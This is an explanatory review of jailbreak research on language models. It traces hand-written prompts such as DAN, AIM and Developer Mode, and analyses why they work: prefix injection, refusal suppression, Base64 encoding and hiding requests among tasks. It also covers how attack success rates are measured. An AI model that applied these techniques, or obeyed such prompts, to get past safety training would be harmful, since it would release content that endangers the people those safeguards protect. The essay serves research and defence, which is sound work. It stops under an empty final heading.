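# Hand-written and machine-generated adversarial prompts against language models, and what the second took from the first

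## What is an adversarial prompt, and what is it trying to defeat?

An adversarial prompt is text that a person writes or a program generates to make a language model produce something its developers trained or instructed it not to produce. People began sharing such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they found most of them by trial and error. From 2023, researchers also built algorithms to generate them. A hand-written prompt may be a page of directions for playing a character, while a generated one may be a plain request followed by apparent gibberish. The stakes have since grown. In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers to comply, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded.

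### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly random (a setting called temperature controls how random), so the same prompt can produce different replies.

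Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, adjusts a model's numerical weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in a vast body of text. Pretraining alone does not make a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large model that had only been pretrained. The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

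Part of that further training teaches the model a format in which every message has a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Software marks each message's role with special tokens, joins the messages into one sequence, and ends it with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore still treats a conversation as one long document to continue, and the first words of its reply influence the rest. A reply that starts with "Sure, here is" seldom turns into a refusal, so many attacks try to control those first few words.

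Refusal itself comes mostly from human preferences. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how Anthropic did it. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two candidate replies at each step. Some asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one, which marked the other as better. From these choices the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score r. In the standard version that Lambert sets out, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

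P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

This procedure gives the model a tendency, rather than a rule, to decline in contexts that resemble the ones where declining scored well. The same weights also encode a tendency to be helpful, and the two conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both produced polite refusals, while chatbots trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke.

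The wording of a question can determine whether a model refuses to answer it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares the responses of o3, a model with refusal training, to two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnic material. Both versions asked for the same information, but o3 fully answered the neutral one and refused the one that sounded more malicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the training reward to a safety score for the answer multiplied by a helpfulness score, so that an unsafe answer gets no reward however innocent the question looks. Most attacks in the early literature targeted the older refusal training.

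### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a response it was trained not to give. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) formally describe an attacker who takes a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour (their mild example asks which tools will cut down a stop sign) and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. They sorted the outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not grade the answers for accuracy.

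Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its developer or user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The line contains no forbidden content, and safety training doesn't teach models never to approve a CV. The attack works because the software's instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in way to separate instructions from text the model should only read.

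The role markers are supposed to make that distinction. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Style influenced the assigned role more than the markers did. In one model, text that read like a user's message still registered as about 88% "user" inside the markers for a tool's output.

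"Prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are used inconsistently. Willison (2024), who had popularised "prompt injection" two years earlier, insisted that it applies only where an application joins trusted and untrusted text, and that jailbreaking means subverting the safety filters built into the model itself. But two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's and MITRE's, file jailbreaking under prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. The two do overlap, since a chat user can fake a system message to get past a refusal. Usually, though, a jailbreak has to overcome the model's trained reluctance, while an injection has to overcome its ranking of sources. Some of the best recent contests between human and automated attackers concern injection, so their results apply only partly to jailbreaks.

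### Access, transfer and perplexity

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how changing each token of the prompt would raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. Access can also fall between the two, since some services return token probabilities as well, according to the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025). Writing prompts by hand requires only a chat window, while gradient methods need the weights and so often can't be used directly on proprietary models, as *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) notes.

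A prompt transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was made for, so an attacker can optimise a prompt on a freely downloadable model and then use it on a closed one. Separately, a prompt is universal if it works for many different requests. Anthropic relied on that distinction in June 2026, when it described the jailbreak behind the government's order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

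Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that, on a geometric average, each token was as improbable as one pick among twenty equally likely options. Fluent prose has low perplexity, while gibberish has very high perplexity. A perplexity filter can therefore catch many machine-generated strings but miss a well-written role-play. NIST mentions attacks that also optimize for low perplexity to evade such filters.

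### Attack success rate

Nearly every comparison of attacks rests on one number, the attack success rate: the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden response, as scored by a stated judge. With n requests and up to K responses to each, the usual form is

ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that passes the judge) / n.

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases whose absence counts as success, a trained classifier or another language model with written criteria. The choice of judge can decide whether an attack appears to work. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with the same 50 requests. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase list and 2.7% by a language-model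 judge. Many of the responses the phrase list counted as successes did not answer the request. For one of the models, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English. On a science-fiction template, however, the language model was more lenient than the trained classifier, with a success rate of 37.3% against zero. The study had no human labels for the individual responses, so it could not settle which judge was more accurate.

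The number of attempts matters about as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, ninety tries give about 60%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 using the best of 392 responses per request, while a gradient method scored 0.31 using only one. They also put plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and the success rate was 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had reached 0.88 on that model, though under a different judge. Some of this is noise. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature, the success rate was 100% by the phrase list and 50% by the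 language-model judge.

Judges also make mistakes unevenly. If a judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures, a true rate α will on average come out as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with a true attack success rate of 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. They also suspect that nonsense suffixes confuse models into rambling replies that judges mistake for compliance, which would inflate the measured success of generated prompts. Programs also tend to get far more attempts than people do. Comparing a hand-written prompt's rate from one paper with a generated prompt's rate from another is therefore not very informative unless the judge and the number of tries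 match.

### From manual to automatic

"Hand-written" and "generated" are the ends of a scale, and most methods lie somewhere between them.

| Kind of method | What people supply | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly manual | The whole prompt | Nothing |
| Filled template | A reusable prompt with a slot | Inserts each request |
| Mutated prompt | One or more seed prompts | Varies them and keeps what works |
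| Attacker model with human strategies | A description of tactics | Writes prompts, often revising them |
| Optimisation from arbitrary tokens | A goal and a starting string | Swaps tokens to get closer to the goal |

Nguyen and colleagues' set-ups show roughly how much work each attack involves. DeepInception, the science-fiction template, needs one insertion and one response per request. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to vary an existing prompt, ran for 100 rounds with 256 candidates in each. For "persuasive prompts", a language model rewrote every request using each of five persuasion techniques. GCG, the best-known gradient method, adjusted a twenty-token suffix over 250 steps and tried 512 candidates per step.

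The scale sorts attacks by how much of the writing a human does, but there are other ways to sort them. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks on individual tokens from attacks at the level of meaning, which puts human writers and attacker models in one class. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts first by access. Those divisions suit someone building a defence. Authorship is more useful for tracing what machine-generated prompts took from hand-written ones, but it hides a human contribution to automatic attacks. A person still chose the optimiser's goal, and may have chosen it after watching hand-written prompts succeed.

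*TASO* (2025) gives the usual account of how automated jailbreaks followed hand-written ones. Early jailbreaks such as DAN ("Do Anything Now", a persona without rules) relied on hand-written templates, and automation followed because human ingenuity did not scale. This explains why people wanted algorithms but not where the methods came from. They may also have come from earlier work on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers were making well before ChatGPT. NIST links today's optimisation attacks to that work, in particular to HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers, and to universal triggers, strings that work whatever the rest of the input. Wei and colleagues point out that the older research aimed to cause errors, whereas a jailbreak draws out something the model can already do.

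NIST's list includes both hand-written and machine-generated attacks meant to make a model begin its reply with a word like "Sure". People writing by hand ask for that opening directly, while optimisers search for a string that produces it. The similarity could come from borrowing, or both groups could have found the same weakness independently. The question is which parts of the automated methods came from the manual attacks and which came from earlier research on adversarial examples.

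## What were the first hand-written jailbreaks, and how did people improve them?

Users found the first jailbreaks of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released it. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several of them. One early method was to tell ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode. This worked on 4 December, but within days ChatGPT was replying that it had only its default mode. Even so, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a retest written about a week after the release, lists the method as only partly patched.

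### DAN and its successors

The best-known jailbreak, DAN, followed in mid-December. Users pasted in a paragraph directing ChatGPT to play the character. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits a college student, Walker, who had seen people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Others there were building "evil" versions of ChatGPT. Walker wanted a neutral one that would ignore the restrictions, and got it after about an hour and a half of testing, as Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different user with the first DAN guide, dated 15 December.

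Within days, some users found that DAN was refusing questions too. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, though the company declined to comment. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered each new version. DAN 2.0 appeared on 16 December. The user behind DAN 2.5, among others, noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023. By February, according to Walker, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough.

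DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February, added a game. The character started with 35 points, called "tokens", lost some whenever it refused, and would "die" at zero. Users had no way to carry out the threat, but many reported that it worked, and the prompt went viral. Two days later, forum posters were wondering whether OpenAI was training ChatGPT to resist the name DAN itself.

Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up Jailbreak Chat (jailbreakchat.com), a website for jailbreak prompts, where he posted his own alongside others from Reddit and elsewhere. Visitors could add prompts, try them and vote them up or down. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported that one prompt on the site, which cast ChatGPT as an evil confidant, worked only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4. A user had already sent Albert another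 prompt for GPT-4 that disguised the forbidden request as a translation task. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and described this kind of public testing as one reason the company deploys its models.

### The parts of a persona prompt

Most persona prompts of this period combine the same few parts. The main part is a character without the model's restrictions. DAN can do anything, and AIM, an "always intelligent" and Machiavellian adviser, is openly immoral. Developer Mode, another popular prompt, recasts the model as a less restricted version of itself. Many prompts also put the character in a fictional frame. In AIM, Niccolò Machiavelli asks the questions. Other prompts are set in a world without laws or inside a simulated computer.

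Next, the writer adds rules against refusing, which state that the character never declines and forbid the usual apologies. The writer also prepares a reminder to send if the model stops playing the role, and usually requires a particular output format. DAN and Developer Mode prompts often ask for two answers to every question, one ordinary and one in character, so the model can refuse in the first and still have the second to write. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a variant of Developer Mode that has the model complain about its policies before ignoring them. Some prompts add a threat or a reward, such as the tokens that the character could gain or lose in DAN 5.0.

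In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested which of these parts matter by removing or altering them in AIM, the most effective prompt in their collection, and asking for misinformation. Human annotators scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Renaming the model's character made little difference, and renaming Machiavelli made only slightly more. Removing either the emphasis on the character's immorality or the rules against refusing cut the share of replies that were not refusals by almost half. Shortening those passages did less damage. Without the demand for detail, the model complied about as often but gave less informative answers. The experiment covered one prompt on one topic and did not test threats, so the evidence for DAN 5.0's token game is still mostly what users posted about it.

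### Jailbreaks in the wild

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues made the first systematic study of the jailbreaks people were sharing. They gathered 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

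Most of the writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only once, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt. Many were close in meaning to harmless role-play prompts for games and stories, which makes them hard to filter by content.

The researchers also grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by how few edits would turn one text into another. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger ones. The original DAN family lasted 276 days and Developer Mode 280. These figures measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which may differ from how long it worked. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the first posts,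 so the figures also leave out the earliest period.

Yu and colleagues sorted their 448 prompts by strategy. The largest category, 218 prompts, asked the model to simulate another AI or a special mode of itself, and another 141 used role-play, so at least four in five prompts asked the model to act as someone or something else. Another 42 dictated the form of the response, for example by giving the model an opening to continue or a program to run. Ten disguised the request as research or a joke, and 37 combined strategies.

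The best prompts worked far better than the typical ones. Shen and colleagues tried five prompts from each of the 11 large families on 390 questions, five times each. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% with a jailbreak on average, and 99.8% with the most effective one. The rate without a jailbreak was high because many questions asked for things like legal advice, which the model often gave anyway. For illegal activity, the three figures were 5.3%, 51.7% and 100%. A persona could also make the model less likely to answer. Success on political lobbying fell from 96.7% to 89.6%, partly because the model refused the task as outside the role of some characters.

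Yu and colleagues measured much lower average success rates, between 20% and 29% for each category across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, even though they had left out prompts with negative votes and counted any reply short of a refusal as a success. Only four of their 448 prompts averaged above 50% across the three models and drew reasonably detailed answers. Longer prompts did somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.2 between length and success. Shen and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.16, but with only 55 prompts they could not rule out chance.

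### Trial and error as a search

Together, these people were searching for prompts that worked. Someone proposed a wording, tested it on the live model, kept it if the model complied and posted it for others to vary. Version numbers recorded successive revisions, and votes on Jailbreak Chat helped select which prompts to keep. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts into families by wording alone, and texts that similar mostly come from copying and editing, so the families are traces of this process.

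The search was noisy because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. A single impressive screenshot therefore proves little, and commenters often ended up discussing whether a posted prompt worked at all. Compliance was also not the only goal, since the maker of DAN 5.0 told Getahun that part of the fun was seeing how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was updating ChatGPT weekly by December 2022, according to its technology chief at the time. Its researchers also had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, according to a passage that Willison (2023) posted in March 2023. A prompt that spreads widely is also easy for the provider to find, and some jailbreak writers seem to have understood this. On Discord, people sharing a family of prompts that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" asked others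 not to share them on public platforms, and the prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Shen and colleagues could measure the effect of patching because OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available. The average success rate of the major jailbreak families was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded as often as before, so the model had not become stricter in general. When the researchers combined the failed jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model refused those too, so it was apparently reacting to the jailbreak text regardless of the request.

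Rewording a prompt can get past that kind of defence. Random typos in 5% of a prompt's words brought the average success rate back up to 38.8%, and typos in 10% raised the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. It usually took fewer than ten altered versions to beat a prompt's original rate, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. Three prompts from the smaller families, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any changes.

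### Who could write one

To see whether writing a jailbreak takes expertise, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five out of ten or lower, and half rated it higher. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with unlimited tries and no example prompts. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT as an assistant.

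Of the 46 novices, 39 began by just asking for the story. All of these requests failed, as did the follow-ups in which 21 novices told the model to override its restrictions. Most of the experts imitated known jailbreaks, including names like DAN. Novices came up with a wider range of ideas. Some claimed they were in danger unless they produced the story, or that they needed an example to help protect the public from fake news. Everyone who claimed to need an example for this purpose got at least one detailed answer. Experts did better overall, and some novices got nothing, but many people with little knowledge succeeded. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

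The task was fairly easy, however, because misinformation was the topic on which existing prompts worked most often in the researchers' own tests. The study shows that a beginner could jailbreak GPT-3.5 on an easy topic, but not how the same people would have done on a harder one such as malware.

One participant had an assistant model write prompts, passed them to the target, and fed the replies back so that the assistant could revise the prompts. Yu and colleagues then automated a similar loop. They took 766 failed prompts from the user study and had a language model revise them by stressing that the target must not refuse, obscuring the sensitive content, and demanding detail. Another model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 10. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts (95%) had succeeded, which is the rate you would expect if each prompt had an independent 3% chance of success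 per round. The 37 that still failed were bare requests of one or two sentences, with no fiction or disguise to build on.

### The same prompts on newer models

Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, but researchers still use its prompts as standard test attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, compares three of them with plain requests on six models. Each figure is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded at least once in five tries.

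| Model | Plain request | DAN | Developer Mode | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 57 | 59 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 33 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, an attacker does better without a jailbreak. The paper suggests this is probably because of safety training against fixed personas. On GPT-3.5, AIM scored 2% and plain requests scored 46%, which fits what Shen and colleagues saw on the November 2023 version.

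The newest proprietary models are even more resistant. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed templates, including a DAN-style role-play, on 7,826 harmful requests. Out of 46,956 attempts per model, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against Claude Fable 5. The six templates together therefore worked for at most about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. An attacker model that could revise its prompts after seeing the replies succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

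Old jailbreaks still work on many open-weight models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 of these models, and AIM was among the three strongest. The best single prompt scored 73% on average, against 44% for plain requests, but only 6% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a contest in which people attacked a model through conversation. When one unusually easy task is left out, DAN was the most successful combined technique, at 31.8%. Some of the contest's tasks, such as extracting a secret word, are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

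The disguises the novices invented have lasted better than the personas. In some of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 that Franco describes, the attacker model presented harmful requests as security training or as information for worried parents.

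## What did hand-written jailbreaks reveal about refusal?

By the middle of 2023 people had shared hundreds of jailbreaks, but no one had systematically explained why they worked. That July, Wei and colleagues compared the common features of popular jailbreaks to how developers train chatbots, and proposed two explanations, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They then used both explanations to write new prompts, reasoning that these should also work if the explanations were right.

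### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely clash in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can make them clash by setting up a prompt where refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very odd way.

GPT-4 refused to answer the paper's stop-sign question. When the prompt also told GPT-4 to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's", it answered. Wei and colleagues think this happens in two steps. Telling a model how to start is a harmless instruction, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the words. In pretraining text a refusal hardly ever follows "Absolutely! Here's", so the model then goes on to list the tools. In symbols,

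P(opening and answer | prompt) = P(opening | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, opening).

The instruction makes the model likely to begin with an affirmative opening, meaning first words that signal compliance, and pretraining makes an answer likely to follow. The paper calls this trick prefix injection.

A related trick, refusal suppression, tells the model not to apologize, add disclaimers, or use words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". Following these rules makes the model less likely to produce the tokens that normally begin a refusal. Once it has started to answer instead, it is much more likely to continue than to switch to a refusal.

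People were already sharing prompts that used both tricks. DAN sets rules for playing the character and also demands that replies start with the label "[DAN]:". Prompts that let the model complain about its policies first also script the next line, which returns to the request. Banning long words can work too, because models usually refuse in polished, professional prose, which uses them.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove this conflict, because it lies in what training rewards. The method behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, maximises roughly

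reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. A model that learned to break off and refuse after "Absolutely! Here's" might earn a better reward, but it would also drift further from the starting model.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to understand a kind of input without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. The paper's example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had released that April, refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64. Large models learn enough Base64 in pretraining to follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably included no encoded requests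 because they look so unnatural.

Other disguises include writing in Morse code, replacing letters with similar-looking numbers, splitting a sensitive word into pieces, and translating the request into another language. An attacker can also leave the request undisguised and place it in the middle of several unrelated tasks, or ask for an article in the style of a website that the model saw in pretraining but that safety training didn't cover.

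On GPT-4, the Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests when the question was encoded and the prompt also asked for an encoded answer. It succeeded on 9% when only the question was encoded, and on 6% when only the answer was. In one failed attempt with an encoded question, GPT-4 wrote out the question in plain English and then refused to answer it. Wei and colleagues concluded that whether a model refuses depends partly on the words it has already written, which prefix injection also exploits.

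This weakness can grow with a model's abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64, so the attack almost never worked on it. The researchers therefore wanted safety mechanisms to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64, for instance, can't flag a harmful request written in it.

### Thirty prompts on three models

The researchers tested the two explanations with 30 prompts, including the plain request and several altered versions for comparison. Four were popular personas from Jailbreak Chat. They used two sets of requests. The first had 16 that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's own attempts to provoke its models. The companies had used such examples to improve their safety training, so these should have been hard targets. The second set had 317 requests written by GPT-4, limited to those that both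 GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had collected the data, and they tried only the three strongest attacks on it. They set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness and labelled the replies by hand.

The table shows the percentage of the 32 requests on which some of the prompts succeeded.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
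|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Compliant opening | 28 | 22 | 0 |
| Neutral opening ("Hello!") | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Rules against refusing | 28 | 25 | 16 |
| The same rules inverted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 question and answer | 3 | 34 | 38 |
| Request hidden among other tasks | 25 | 44 | 47 |
| AIM | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Evil Confidant | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 97 | 50 | 9 |
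| Compliant opening, rules and Base64 | 0 | 56 | 66 |
| Those three plus style, website and format demands | 3 | 94 | 81 |

The case for competing objectives depends mostly on two comparisons. If any fixed opening could distract a model from refusing, "Hello!" should have worked about as well as a compliant opening. On GPT-4, "Hello!" succeeded on two of 32 requests and the compliant opening on seven. With so few requests, that gap could be luck. Even if the compliant opening succeeded everywhere that "Hello!" did, two equally good prompts would differ by that much about 6% of the time. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is stronger, with nine successes for the compliant opening and one for "Hello!".

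In the other comparison, the rules against refusing succeeded on eight requests to GPT-4. The inverted rules, which invited the model to consider apologising and adding disclaimers, succeeded on none. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the inverted rules may encourage refusal. The plain request is probably a fairer baseline, and it succeeded once.

The strongest attacks remained effective on the 317 unseen requests. The longest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3. AIM succeeded on 86% with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3. At least one of the three attacks worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3.

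These rates count any harmful, on-topic answer, however poor. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored 37 jailbreaks on how specific and convincing the answers were, and most did much worse than their inventors had reported. To test whether the jailbreaks themselves made the answers worse, they tried them on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and on ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers. Unusual encodings, such as Base64, seemed particularly damaging.

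### Refusing a form instead of a purpose

AIM, the Machiavellian adviser, was the most successful of the shared personas on GPT-4 but failed completely on Claude v1.3. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and in that narrow sense the training worked. But the researchers also put a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", into each prompt. Claude v1.3 refused to answer it inside both AIM and Evil Confidant, another openly immoral persona. It seems to have learned to refuse prompts like these whatever the user asks.

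Claude v1.3's refusals did not consistently follow from a request's purpose. It refused the harmless unicorn question in at least one persona, but it answered 47% of the harmful requests when they were hidden among other tasks and 38% when they were written in Base64. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the attacks worked.

Developer Mode is a partial exception. Wei and colleagues' detailed results show that Claude v1.3 answered the harmless question inside both versions of Developer Mode, and that one version succeeded on 9% of the harmful requests. Their text says instead that every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3 and that it refused the harmless question in these prompts. Inside Developer Mode, then, the model mostly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence that it refused prompts because of their form comes from two personas and a single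 harmless question, although it fits what Shen and colleagues saw later in 2023, when an updated GPT-3.5 refused even to add 1 and 1 inside an old jailbreak.

GPT-4 was inconsistent in a different way. It refused every harmful request with the Evil Confidant prompt but answered three quarters of them with the AIM prompt, although both personas are openly unethical. When the researchers moved the Evil Confidant text from the user's message to the system message, it succeeded on 53% of requests. The requests and the persona were unchanged, though some difference is unsurprising because system messages carry more authority.

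*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the problem persists. It describes attacks that leave a text unfinished because the model tends to complete it. Training a model to refuse some kinds of unfinished text made it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns instead of the underlying concept.

### How well do the explanations hold up?

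The best evidence for the two explanations is that they led to new prompts that worked better than the ones people had found by trial and error. But the new prompts could have worked for other reasons. Wei and colleagues could observe which prompts got answers, but they could not inspect the weights or training data of any model they tested, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. For example, it is plausible that safety training included no Base64, but they could not check.

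The two categories also overlap. The paper lists requests for unusual output formats, such as JSON (a structured data format), under mismatched generalization, but it describes its own JSON attack as a kind of style injection, which it classifies under competing objectives.

Persona jailbreaks can also be explained either by competing objectives or by a gap in the training data. A persona sets instruction-following against safety, but it is also a situation that early safety training may have covered badly. Claude v1.3 apparently learned to refuse some personas from examples, and it also refused every request that came with a compliant opening. Extra examples shouldn't help much if the conflict lies only in the training objective. Almost any case of competing objectives can be redescribed as a gap in the training data. For example, a model is unlikely to break off after "Absolutely! Here's"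 unless its training included refusals that begin that way.

Researchers still sort jailbreaks into competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and sometimes still have trouble separating the two. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) puts prefix injection in the first category and Base64 in the second. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) mainly attributes the success of harmful requests written as poems to mismatched generalization, and of those written as tales to competing objectives, but adds that both are probably at work at the same time.

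Combined attacks are even harder to classify. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with prompts that combined an expert persona, a demand that the model rate its confidence in JSON, and a table contrasting good and bad answers, presented as teaching material. They report that success rose from 14.3% with a single element to 71.4% with all three. They take this as support for mismatched generalization, on the grounds that safety training had covered the elements separately but not together.

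The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The researchers wrote 70 requests in seven categories, but their breakdown by element counts successful categories, so 14.3% is one category out of seven and 71.4% is five. They tested only the table alone, so they did not show that the model resists either of the other two elements on its own. The table and the self-rating together also succeeded in five categories, so adding the persona made no measurable difference.

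Even if the rise is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Claiming an educational purpose, as their table does, exploits competing objectives by Shida and colleagues' definition. They propose that the combination may also be unlike anything in the safety training. They also suggest that several demands at once overload the model until it stops following the rules. Replacing the self-rating with an equally demanding task unrelated to the answer, such as counting words, would help test this, since the attack should work just as well if overload is the cause. The study has no such control.

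So the two explanations are more useful for writing jailbreaks than for diagnosing why a particular one worked. Someone who wanted to automate the writing didn't need that diagnosis.

### Two findings a program could use

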